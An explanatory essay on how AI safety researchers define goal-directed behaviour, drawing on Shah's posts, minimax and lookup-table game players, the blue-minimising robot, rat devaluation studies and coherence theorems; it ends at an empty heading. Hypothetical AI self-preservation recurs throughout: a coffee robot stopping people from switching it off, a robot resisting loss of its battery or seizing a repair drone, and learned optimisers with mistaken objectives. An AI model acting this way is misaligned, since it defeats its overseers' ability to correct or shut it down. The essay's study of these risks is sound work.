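# What counts as goal-directed behaviour, and why AI safety researchers' intuitions about it differ

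## The argument from misspecified goals and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that aims at some outcome. A person who walks to a shop for milk, finds it shut and goes on to the next shop is behaving in a goal-directed way, but a leaf blowing down the same street is not. The distinction matters in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, because researchers often describe a future AI system as something that pursues goals, then work out what anything with goals would do. Several of the field's best-known arguments take this form. Researchers agree about the shopper and the leaf, but they disagree about what else counts as goal-directed, such as a thermostat, a program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored list of moves, or an assistant that does whatever its user approves of. They therefore also disagree about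 how far those arguments apply to the systems that people will build.

Much of the present debate goes back to four posts that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published in December 2018 and January 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion in the field. They belong to a longer series, *Value Learning*, about the proposal to make AI safe by giving it the correct utility function, roughly a numerical ranking of outcomes that captures what people value. In the last of the four, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah recalls that he entered the field thinking of this as the problem to solve, and that he worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour when their biases are unknown. He has since grown pessimistic about this approach. He attributes his original view to an assumption, found throughout the writing on AI risk he had read, that any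 superintelligent system must be maximising some utility function over the long term. Authors seldom stated this assumption but drew inferences that depended on it, which made it hard to notice and question.

### The argument and its unstated premise

Shah's first post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), opens with what he calls the Misspecified Goal argument. Very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will turn against us. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

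1. Very intelligent AI systems will have goals.
2. They will be able to make long-term plans to achieve those goals.
3. The people who build them will get the goals at least slightly wrong.
4. A system that plans well for a slightly wrong goal will work against the people who gave it that goal.

The argument concludes that very intelligent AI systems will work against us. Shah states it in a single sentence, where the wrong goal is only an "if" and the word "their" implies that the systems will have goals at all.

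When a commenter asked for a citation, Shah replied that he had looked briefly and found no good one. He knew the argument from conversation, and assumed by default that it was the main reason for worrying about AI among people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, but didn't work there. He added that he accepts the argument if the AI has goals, so his disagreement is with the assumption that it has them.

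The argument also needs the concept of a goal to explain how a slightly wrong goal leads to a hostile system. Shah illustrates this with the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot with the goal of fetching coffee will stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Nobody programmed the robot to guard its switch, and perhaps nobody has ever reached for the switch before, so we can predict this only by asking which action would best serve the goal. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that the robot will keep pursuing its goal in a new situation. If the robot just repeats movements that worked last week, there is no particular reason to expect it to resist.

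Instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. Shah regards pursuing them as a consequence of goal-directedness rather than its definition, because power helps with goals in general and does not pick out any one of them.

A slightly wrong goal is dangerous only if it is a certain kind of goal. In his second post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah considers a utility function that gives a 1 to some world-histories (whole courses of events over time) and a 0 to the rest. Suppose someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That utility function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The danger arises when the mistake concerns a high-level concept, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. Shah says that utility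 functions that can go wrong in this way are a very particular selection from all the possible ones, and that they are the ones that lead to goal-directed behaviour.

The strength of the argument also depends on what people mean when they say that a system has a goal. They may mean that assuming a goal accurately predicts the system's behaviour in new situations, in which case the forecast about the off switch holds. Or they may mean only that they have no idea how the system does what it does, and that "it wants to win" is the best model they can come up with. If they then predict that the system will seize power, they are applying a poor model to an extreme case, where it deserves less trust than usual. Shah did not think anyone would endorse this second form of the argument, but he suspected that it explains some of the argument's appeal, because people use goals as the default explanation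 for anything that does interesting things.

### Where the goals would come from

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* distinguishes two reasons that could support the premise that advanced systems will have goals. One is that any intelligent system must be goal-directed. The other is that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems.

The first claim is usually supported by coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules does worse by its own standards. A superintelligent agent would presumably avoid any such losses that we could notice, and from this it is easy to conclude that it will have a consistent set of aims and pursue them. Some authors have instead made having goals part of the definition of AI. *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by Steve Omohundro that is a standard source on instrumental subgoals,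 does this in a passage Shah quotes, which says that calling a system an artificial intelligence means that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro's conclusions about self-protection may well follow from that definition, but they cannot then be evidence for it.

Shah argues against the inference from intelligence to goals by describing an agent that knows how the world will develop and how to intervene in it, but never uses this knowledge to choose its actions. The agent seems intelligent and seems to want nothing. Shah agrees that no one would ever build it, but he points out that this is a fact about people who build things, so it belongs to the other line of support.

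A commenter under Shah's first post set out the other line's version of the argument. The commenter was probably Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, who made a similar point about competition under Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. The argument starts from the observation that at least some humans are goal-directed at least some of the time. People can probably create artificial agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and some will be very tempted to build them to get what they want. The most obvious way for everyone else to compete with those agents or defend against them is to build similar ones. If by then nobody knows how to specify the goals correctly, and nobody has found another way to stop or withstand such agents, agents with the wrong goals will control the future. The commenter called this outcome possibly catastrophic. How bad it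 is would depend on what the correct ethics is and how much of what matters the wrong goals capture.

In the commenter's argument, machines have goals because their owners want results, so intelligence need not bring goals with it. The argument would hold even if most very intelligent systems had no goals, as long as some people built systems that did and their rivals felt obliged to follow. It does depend on empirical claims about temptation and competition, any of which could be false.

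Another commenter doubted the claim about defence, suggesting that agents that are not primarily goal-directed might be good at holding off those that are, especially if they come first and keep the others from gaining power. The reply was that humans are not safe agents either. An AI system without goals of its own could still change people's surroundings so fast that nobody knows whether human judgement remains reliable in the new conditions. Preventing this would raise many of the same philosophical problems as specifying a safe goal.

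Shah thought the rival version was a good argument. He also expected economic pressure to make superintelligent systems goal-directed by default, though he did not regard this as "set in stone", and he thought the argument left room for remedies other than finding the right goal. In the exchange under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Wei Dai argued that goal-directed agents are efficient "for free", whereas any alternative has to be both safe and efficient, and competition may push it back towards goal-directedness. Shah answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and that it might be possible to convince everyone who matters of the danger. He granted that people might build such systems anyway, because they underestimate the risk or are in a race. Shah and Wei Dai disagree largely about how companies and governments behave, and examples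 such as the thermostat have little bearing on that question.

Even on the rival version, though, machines that people build to serve their goals may well not resist being switched off. Some account of goal-directedness is still needed to tell how often such machines would resist.

### The terms

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts. A commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella is an agent. Shah also applies the word to systems that he thinks have no goals, so calling something an agent does not imply that it has goals.

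A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can meet. If the commuter only sees grey or blue skies, her whole policy is to take an umbrella when the sky is grey and not when it is blue. Her neighbour may follow the same policy because he copies her.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. The commuter might give 10 to arriving dry with her hands free, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to arriving soaked.

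The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she takes the action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the umbrella. With a 10 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 9, so the maximiser leaves it.

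An agent may actually compute this sum, or it may only behave as if it did. Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. The "as if" description is much weaker because every possible policy maximises some utility function, as the twitching robot example illustrates.

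Proposed definitions of goal-directedness divide along a similar line. A *behavioural definition* considers only what a system does, or would do, in various situations. We could test the commuter by taking her umbrella and seeing whether she finds another way to stay dry. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a definition of this kind, in which a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A *structural definition* requires something inside the system, such as a represented goal or a search over plans. In the commuter's case, we would look for a wish to stay dry and a mental comparison of ways to do it.

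*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* considers a structural and a behavioural definition and finds problems with both. Under the structural definition, a goal-directed agent searches over possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. Shah argues that this structure is not necessary, because many humans are goal-directed although no goal is "baked into the brain" for choosing their actions. He also argues that it is not sufficient, since an agent could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A. Under the behavioural definition, an agent is goal-directed if one can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. This definition depends on what counts as a goal. Shah says that "human well-being" should count and "follow this particular policy" should not, because otherwise every system would be goal-directed.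 He admits that he has no theoretical way to tell the two kinds apart.

Anyone who uses these definitions in the Misspecified Goal argument also has something different to prove with each type. The argument is a forecast about how a system will behave in new situations. A behavioural definition already includes that forecast, so it is hard to establish that a system meets it before the new situation arises. An engineer with good enough tools for looking inside the system might be able to check a structural definition beforehand, but would then have to show that the goal found there governs what the system does when its circumstances change.

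### Why researchers argue from examples

Shah never formally defined goal-directed behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he says he relied on "fuzzy intuitions" to identify it. A reply from December 2019, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah can prove the first with a short construction, but he supports the second only with examples of a few simple systems that he expects readers to recognise as having no goals. The reply accepts that his reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

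Researchers in this debate usually give examples of systems simple enough for everyone to see exactly how they work, so that any disagreement about them cannot be about the facts. If a proposed definition classifies a system in a way that seems wrong, researchers must reject either the definition or their intuition about the system. The method's weakness is that intuitions differ, and a reader's sense of whether the word "goal" fits a system may have little to do with whether that system would resist being switched off.

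Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) described goal-directedness as "in dire need of deconfusion". Deconfusion is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's term for making an idea clear enough to discuss without accidentally talking nonsense. Shimi's list of open problems included what should count as a goal and how having a goal differs from being good at achieving it. Shimi thought an answer could take forms such as a mathematical formalisation or a list of accepted examples with different levels of goal-directedness.

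One can also state the worry in a way that depends less on the word "goal". In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah described an AI system that competently achieves some goal, or shows "some sort of competent behavior", that its designers did not intend. His example was a calendar-scheduling system that also starts sending emails on the user's behalf. This version covers more cases than the Misspecified Goal argument but supports fewer predictions about each one. Someone who knows only that the system is competent at sending unwanted emails cannot infer that it will try to stay switched on.

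No accepted definition seems to have replaced the intuitions since. Forum authors were still linking to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* in December 2025 and February 2026, so it is still a point of reference, though people also link to posts they think are outdated. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, August 2025) provides more direct evidence. It examines the assumptions behind behavioural tests and behind "mechanistic" tests, which look for goals in a model's internal states, and reports technical and conceptual problems with both. It concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". This is a much stronger claim than that the field has not yet agreed on a measure, and a researcher could reject it and still have no definition to offer. If it is correct, two people could know everything about a system and still disagree about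 whether it has a goal, without either being mistaken.

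## The lookup table and the searching player

Shah's first example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the ways the game could continue and picks the move that turns out best. The other plays the move listed for the current position in a lookup table, which stores a move for every position. The two programs make the same move in every position, yet Shah finds it natural to call only the first goal-driven. Their past games can't justify this distinction, so he looks for the difference in what each program would do if the rules changed.

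### One position, two rules

The searching program uses an algorithm called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always reply as well as possible. It lists every move open to it, every reply to each of those moves, and so on until each line of play ends in a completed row or a full board. It scores the finished games from the point of view of one side, say crosses, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it works backwards to the present. Writing V for the value of a position to crosses:

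- if the game is over, V is the score
- if crosses moves next, V is the largest value among the positions one move later
- if noughts moves next, V is the smallest value among the positions one move later

From an empty board this takes too much arithmetic to follow on paper, but near the end of a game it is short. Suppose crosses is to move here, with the empty squares numbered:

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
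 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 X | O | 9
```

Playing 3 completes the top row and wins, so it is worth +1. If crosses plays 6 instead, noughts can reply at 9, which lets crosses complete the top row, or at 3, which leads to a draw. Noughts will choose 3, so playing 6 is worth 0. If crosses plays 9, noughts completes the middle row at 6 and wins, so playing 9 is worth −1. The searching program therefore plays 3. A table of perfect moves also lists 3 for this position, so both programs win.

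Shah reverses the rule so that whoever completes three in a row loses. The searching program goes through the same lines of play but scores their endings by the new rule. Playing 3 loses at once, and playing 6 loses two moves later, because noughts takes 9 and crosses has to complete the top row at 3. If crosses plays 9, noughts has to take 3, because taking 6 would complete its middle row. Crosses then fills 6, and the game ends in a draw.

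| Crosses plays | Value if three in a row wins | Value if three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 |

The searching program therefore plays 9, which was its worst move under the old rule. The lookup-table program still plays 3 and loses. Shah says that it will now lose to "any opponent with half a brain", and that only the searching program looks as if it is trying to win. He doubts that following the table counts as a goal, because it would be such a weird and complicated one.

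### What the reversal tests

Shah describes the searching program as looking at the position and the rules of the game, which gives it an advantage here because it receives the new rule when the rule changes. If its programmer had instead written "three crosses in a row scores +1" into the code, the program would still search just as far ahead and just as accurately after the reversal, but it would calculate values for the old rule. It would play 3 and lose on the same move as the table player.

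Losing the reversed game therefore doesn't show that a program has no goal. A different change does separate the hard-coded searcher from the table. If we go back to the ordinary rule and glue a coin over square 3 so that neither side can use it, the table's only entry for this position is still 3. The hard-coded searcher, provided it receives a list of legal moves, finds that 9 would let noughts complete the middle row and that 6 holds the draw, so it plays 6. We can predict this by assuming that its goal is to complete a row and to stop noughts from completing one. This differs from the goal of winning under whatever rules are in force, but it seems no less of a goal.

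The Misspecified Goal argument also gives more reason to worry about the hard-coded searcher than about the table player. Both go wrong after the reversal, but a covered square is enough to defeat the table player, while the searcher would find a way around it and keep playing for the wrong result. Shah's example treats adapting to a new rule as the sign that a system has a goal. The argument, however, is about systems that adapt their means while pursuing a fixed end that people don't want.

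The table can be improved too. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, many of which can never arise in play. A table with one entry per board for the ordinary rule and another for the reversed rule needs fewer than 40,000 entries. It would play 9 in the example, as Shah's searcher does, and pass his test. Yet it works in exactly the same way as the table that failed and differs only in having more entries.

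One could reply that the test requires a new situation, and that the reversal is no longer new once the table has entries for it. If the tester changes the rule again, the table fails again. The board has eight lines of three, a rule could count any selection of them, and completing a line could mean winning or losing. That gives 2⁸ × 2 = 512 rules, and a table would need about ten million entries to cover them all. The searcher needs only a short description of each rule. Somebody who knows how the searcher works also has reason to expect it to cope with the 512th rule, whereas a table's success under 511 rules is no reason to expect success under the last. The reply works as long as new situations remain. If a table covered every situation a program would ever meet, no test of its behaviour could distinguish it from a searcher.

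### Where the goal went

A table of perfect moves has to be produced somehow, and the obvious way is to run minimax on every position and write down the results. A commenter under Shah's post made this point by adapting an older argument about consciousness and giant lookup tables, and suggested that goal-directed behaviour might go into creating the table, or even into specifying it. The person who replied agreed that some goal or desire picks out the behaviour we want from the large space of possible behaviours, but said it need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

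When the rule changes, it matters whether the goal is in the program or in its programmers. If the programmers are still around, they will notice the losses, run minimax with the new rule and issue a new table, so that they and the table together behave much like the searcher. If they have moved on, the table player keeps losing. The programmers' goal explains the table's entries, but it predicts the program's play only in the conditions they planned for.

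Seven years before Shah's post, Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) described a machine with the same weakness. The robot has a camera and a laser. It repeatedly rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round, and fires at any part of the image where the amount of blue passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres in front of itself. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. When someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, it does not resist or correct for the effect, and from then on it shoots yellow things.

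The robot computes its response to each image from a short rule, without a stored list like the noughts-and-crosses player's, so the size of a table can't explain why it fails in new situations. Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module. The module learns exactly what a hologram projector is, but the robot still fires at the hologram because nothing connects that knowledge to the laser. Shah describes an abstract version of the same case, an agent that understands the world but never uses its understanding to choose an action.

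A more careful description of the robot's goal would be to reduce whatever looks blue to its present visual system, except for holograms. Alexander compares such refinements to overfitting a curve, since each failure adds another clause and the description never predicts a failure before it happens. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal belonged to the department, and became what Alexander calls a lost purpose as soon as someone turned it into code.

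A commenter under Alexander's post explained in general terms what the robot lacks: its decisions are not controlled by how the future depends on them. Experimental psychologists have been testing animals for something very close to this kind of control since around 1980.

### The same test on rats

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) surveys research in which a learned action counts as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that past rewards have ingrained, and the animal produces it whatever the outcome is now worth. Habits are automatic and need little computation but are inflexible, while goal-directed control is flexible but needs a lot. A rat that presses a lever for food could be doing either, and watching it press is not enough to tell which.

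Outcome devaluation is the standard way to find out. Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981, and *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes its design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it produced no pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free ones. All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one food, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever used to produce.

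The devaluation did not eliminate all responding. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's later recollection of "some residual responding", which the experimenters suspected was habit.

An earlier experiment by Adams, from 1980, had the opposite result. Nelson (2006) describes the training in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. The rats had one session in which every press earned a sucrose pellet, then four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute on average. Adams then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When pressing earned no pellets, these rats pressed as much as the rats without the aversion. Once pressing earned pellets again, they pressed less. They had learned to dislike the food, but this affected their pressing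 only after pressing had earned them the food again. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports the same pattern in a more recent experiment.

Psychologists withhold the food during the test because, if the animal can learn from new rewards, a habit will eventually adjust and look like goal-directed behaviour. Similarly, a noughts-and-crosses table player whose owner corrects its entries after every loss would recover after some number of reversed games, so the informative move is the first one after the change, before any feedback.

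Perez and Dickinson trace the conflict between the 1980 and 1981 results to how the lever delivered pellets. In 1981 each press had a fixed chance of producing a pellet, however much time had passed (a ratio schedule). In 1980 pellets became available with time, so pressing faster soon stopped bringing more of them (an interval schedule). In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats on the two schedules. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones, whether the schedules were matched on how often a press was rewarded or on the rate of reward. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it. Long practice does not always produce a habit. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats trained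 on ratio schedules remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, and that their goal-directed control appeared to grow.

Verdicts of "habit" call for caution because they usually rest on failing to find an effect. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012), rats that had worked for a mixture of sucrose and ethanol on an interval schedule showed no significant drop in pressing after devaluation (17 devalued rats against 13 controls, p = 0.53). Pressing did drop in rats that had worked for sucrose alone, also on an interval schedule (17 against 11, p = 0.026), and in rats that had worked for the mixture on a ratio schedule (16 against 13, p = 0.039). But when the researchers tested whether the devaluation effect differed between the groups, neither comparison was significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.16). The data are compatible with only the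 first group having formed a habit, but do not establish it.

In the computational theory that Dolan and Dayan describe, the rats closely resemble Shah's two players. Under model-based control, the agent uses a learned model of its environment to build a tree of possible actions and their results, then searches the tree for the best course. It evaluates each result afresh, so it responds at once when an outcome loses its value. Under model-free control, the agent stores a running estimate of how well things have gone after each choice and consults that instead of searching. When the outcome changes, these estimates are out of date until new experience corrects them. They summarise past rewards, whereas Shah's table contains only moves, but both fail in the same circumstances.

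In one of the human experiments in the survey, Wunderlich and colleagues gave people a three-step decision tree in which a computer opponent chose the middle step by minimax, so doing well required thinking ahead. They also drilled the same people on simple pairs of options until the choice was routine. Brain scans showed that activity in the anterior caudate tracked the values of options further down the tree, while activity in the putamen tracked only the stored values of the well-practised pairs. In a different task, by Daw and colleagues, a mixture of planning ahead and relying on stored values best explained people's choices, in proportions that varied widely from person to person. People seem to use both methods at once, unlike Shah's players, which each use only one.

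*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, July 2026) bears directly on the hard-coded searcher. In several earlier experiments, people worked for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were full. Many kept responding for that snack after only a day's training, which some researchers took as evidence that the task creates habits very fast. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among the 107 students they analysed, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, the amount of training made no difference, and most people adjusted to the loss. Habit-like responding was more common in those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. The researchers found the same link when they reanalysed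 two earlier datasets, although they had not registered that analysis in advance. A correlation of this kind can't rule out that some participants had formed habits.

The same ambiguity arises when a noughts-and-crosses player keeps completing rows after the reversal. It may be reading moves from a table or searching hard for an outcome that no one else values any more, and we cannot tell which from a single reversed game.

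### Looking inside or watching what happens

One way to settle such a case is to open the program and see whether it contains a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. By this standard, both searching players are optimisers, but the blue-minimising robot and any lookup table, however many rules it covers, are not.

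Their reason for looking inside comes from machine learning, where engineers let a training process adjust a model until it scores well instead of writing the program themselves. Imagine training a model only on ordinary noughts and crosses. The table, the hard-coded searcher and the searcher that reads the rules would all earn perfect scores, so the engineers could not tell from the scores which one they had produced until the rules changed. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a learned model that is itself an optimiser and whose objective matched the designers' only during training. They expect pressure towards simple models to make learned optimisers more likely, since a short search procedure can replace many stored answers.

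Adam Shimi argued for the opposite view in a 2020 post, *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*. He reasoned that people want to know how goal-directed a system is so they can predict whether it will be safe and whether it can compete with other systems, and that both depend only on what it does. On this view, two systems that would behave identically in every environment should be judged equally goal-directed, even if one is a huge table. Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, suggests the same conclusion. Richard Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness are closer to Hubinger's view, since they include internal features such as self-awareness.

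Shimi's definition covers behaviour in "every environment", and Shah's original players behave alike only while the rules stay the same, so a behavioural definition can separate them as easily as a structural one. The two approaches disagree about the complete table, which has a correct entry for every situation it will ever meet. Hubinger's definition excludes it, while Shimi's treats it exactly like the searcher. If one entry tells the machine to block the hand of a person reaching for the off switch, that person has the same problem whether the machine searched for the move or looked it up. Shimi's definition therefore seems to draw the line in the better place for the purposes of the Misspecified Goal argument.

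It offers much less help with testing, because nobody can observe a system in every environment, and a machine that acts in the world at large faces too many situations for anyone to write out its complete table. A real system that keeps doing well in unfamiliar circumstances is presumably computing its actions somehow, and knowing how can greatly improve our predictions. Shah gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Someone who knows only that it "wants to win" would expect it to deal with whatever an opponent tries. But if they also know that it learned by playing against itself, they can predict that it has never seen certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Facts about how the system came to be are evidence about its behaviour here, and a researcher can use them without making them part of the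 definition.

Finding a search inside a system doesn't prove that the system is goal-directed either. Shah's counterexample was an agent that picks actions by their first letter. A commenter under his post thought this was easy to fix by requiring that the measure of goodness not depend on how the program labels things. The same requirement would exclude a program that searches for a random objective, stops as soon as one of its memory registers holds a particular number, and outputs whatever policy it was considering when it stopped. The commenter then asked for an example of a system that searches but isn't goal-directed, and that doesn't depend on how things are labelled.

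Wei Dai had offered a harder case under Alexander's post in 2011, although he wasn't answering that question. He replaced the blue-minimising robot with one that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. This robot predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it has a utility function in which blue cells are bad. It chooses actions by their predicted results, yet behaves just as the original does, even towards holograms. Wei Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells. One commenter guessed that it wants to minimise the blue cells that exist according to its current model, which probably corresponds to no coherent utility function over the real world. Another pointed out that if nothing in the utility function requires the grid to match reality, altering the camera would serve the robot as well as firing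 the laser. Someone who had read the robot's utility function would still have to work out whether to expect it to tamper with its camera.

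## The twitching robot and the claim that everything maximises something

Wei Dai's grid robot has a utility function because someone wrote one for it. Coherence arguments have persuaded many people that any sufficiently intelligent agent will act as if it had a utility function, and will therefore have goals. One of Shah's counterexamples to this argument is a robot that only twitches.

### Three pennies

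Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. It gives a trader the apple and a penny for a cherry, then the cherry and a penny for a banana, and then the banana and a penny for an apple. It now has an apple again but three pennies fewer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

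Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No assignment of numbers to the fruits can represent the agent's preferences, because it would need U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple), which makes the apple's number larger than itself. An agent that ranks the three fruits in any consistent order will refuse at least one of the trades. Shah describes the general pattern in his second post, originally titled *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. An agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

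The best-known theorem in this area is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from a set of mutually exclusive outcomes and the lotteries over them, such as a 50 per cent chance of an apple and a 50 per cent chance of a cherry. The agent's preferences between lotteries must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
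- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in its preferences, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

The theorem proves that there is then a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility:

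sum over outcomes of L(outcome) × u(outcome) > sum over outcomes of M(outcome) × u(outcome)

The theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are or which numbers they are assigned. Shah describes it as a way of writing down choices compactly. Recording an agent's choice between every pair of ten outcomes takes 45 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. If the agent also meets the theorem's other conditions, ten numbers determine its choices among all of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

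Shah also asks readers to imagine a deterministic world in which an AI system can predict everything. The system would never face a lottery, so most of the theorem's conditions would not apply, and the theorem would imply only that the system's choices are transitive. Perfect foresight would hardly make the system safer, so if the theorem could establish that AI is dangerous, it should be able to do so here from transitivity alone. Shah thinks such an argument obviously could not work.

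Avoiding losses may also not require all four conditions. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. If it holds A and declines to trade it for B because it doesn't prefer B, it misses the chance to then trade B for A+. A contributor to *Why not subagents* argues that an agent following the Caprice Rule can avoid such losses while its preferences stay incomplete, as long as it foresees that both trades are available. The contributor anticipates the objection that real agents are sometimes too short-sighted for this.

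### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's main objection grants the theorem in full. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that for any history h of observations and actions we know which action it takes next. We can then construct a utility function for it:

1. For every history h and action a, set U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h.
2. Set U(h, a) = 0 for every other action.
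3. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most that anything can score.
4. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever the probabilities are.

The construction works for any policy, whether it belongs to a chess champion or to a machine that always picks the option whose name begins with A. Shah noted that an earlier paper had given the same construction. One of that paper's authors pointed out in the comments that the construction needs a small correction if the agent's run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy is to walk for two steps, step off a ledge at the third, and keep walking in any other circumstances. Following the policy scores 3 before the run ends. Refusing to step off scores 0 at that step but earns another 97 points if the run lasts a hundred steps, so the robot would score higher by departing from the policy. The correction is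 to score the history as a whole, giving 1 if every action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that the run never ends.

Any policy can be described as maximising expected utility, so knowing that a system fits this description doesn't help us predict what it will do. One commenter had long called a utility function fitted to behaviour after the fact a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

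### Robots that twitch

A commenter objected that a twitching robot could still be a threat, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might seize resources to protect itself. Shah replied that his robot isn't trying to twitch, and adopted another commenter's suggestion to describe it as a random number generator connected to motor controls. If it breaks down, we can say that it was maximising a function that assigned a value of 1 to breaking down at that exact moment, but no such function plays any part in how it works.

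We can see the difference by giving the robot a charger and a battery that lasts ten steps. If it spends one step charging instead of twitching, it runs for a hundred steps in total. The randomly driven robot has no tendency to use the charger, so it stops after ten steps unless it gets there by accident. A robot that wants as many twitches as possible compares 10 twitches with 99 and goes to the charger. It would also have a reason to resist a person who tried to take its battery away, because losing the battery would mean fewer twitches.

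Even a robot that does value twitching need not behave like this. Another commenter proposed a function in which a twitch at step t is worth (1/3)^t. A twitch at step 0 is worth 1, and all later twitches together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. The same ratio holds at every step, so the robot would always lose value by missing a twitch to secure future ones. It therefore ignores the charger and twitches until its battery runs out.

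The first commenter then asked what would happen if something stopped this robot from twitching for a while. The robot would have no present twitch to lose, so it might do whatever let it twitch again soonest, which might include gaining control of a repair drone. The reply was that the case can't arise in the standard mathematical model of an agent, because every action is always available, and that with a different model one could write a different function under which always twitching is optimal. The commenter answered that real agents can break. Both points seem right. One can always find a function that fits a complete policy, but a function chosen to fit what a robot has done so far doesn't determine what it will do when its circumstances change. To predict that, we need to know whether anything in the robot computes the value of twitching, and nothing in the randomly driven robot does.

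### Whole histories and momentary states

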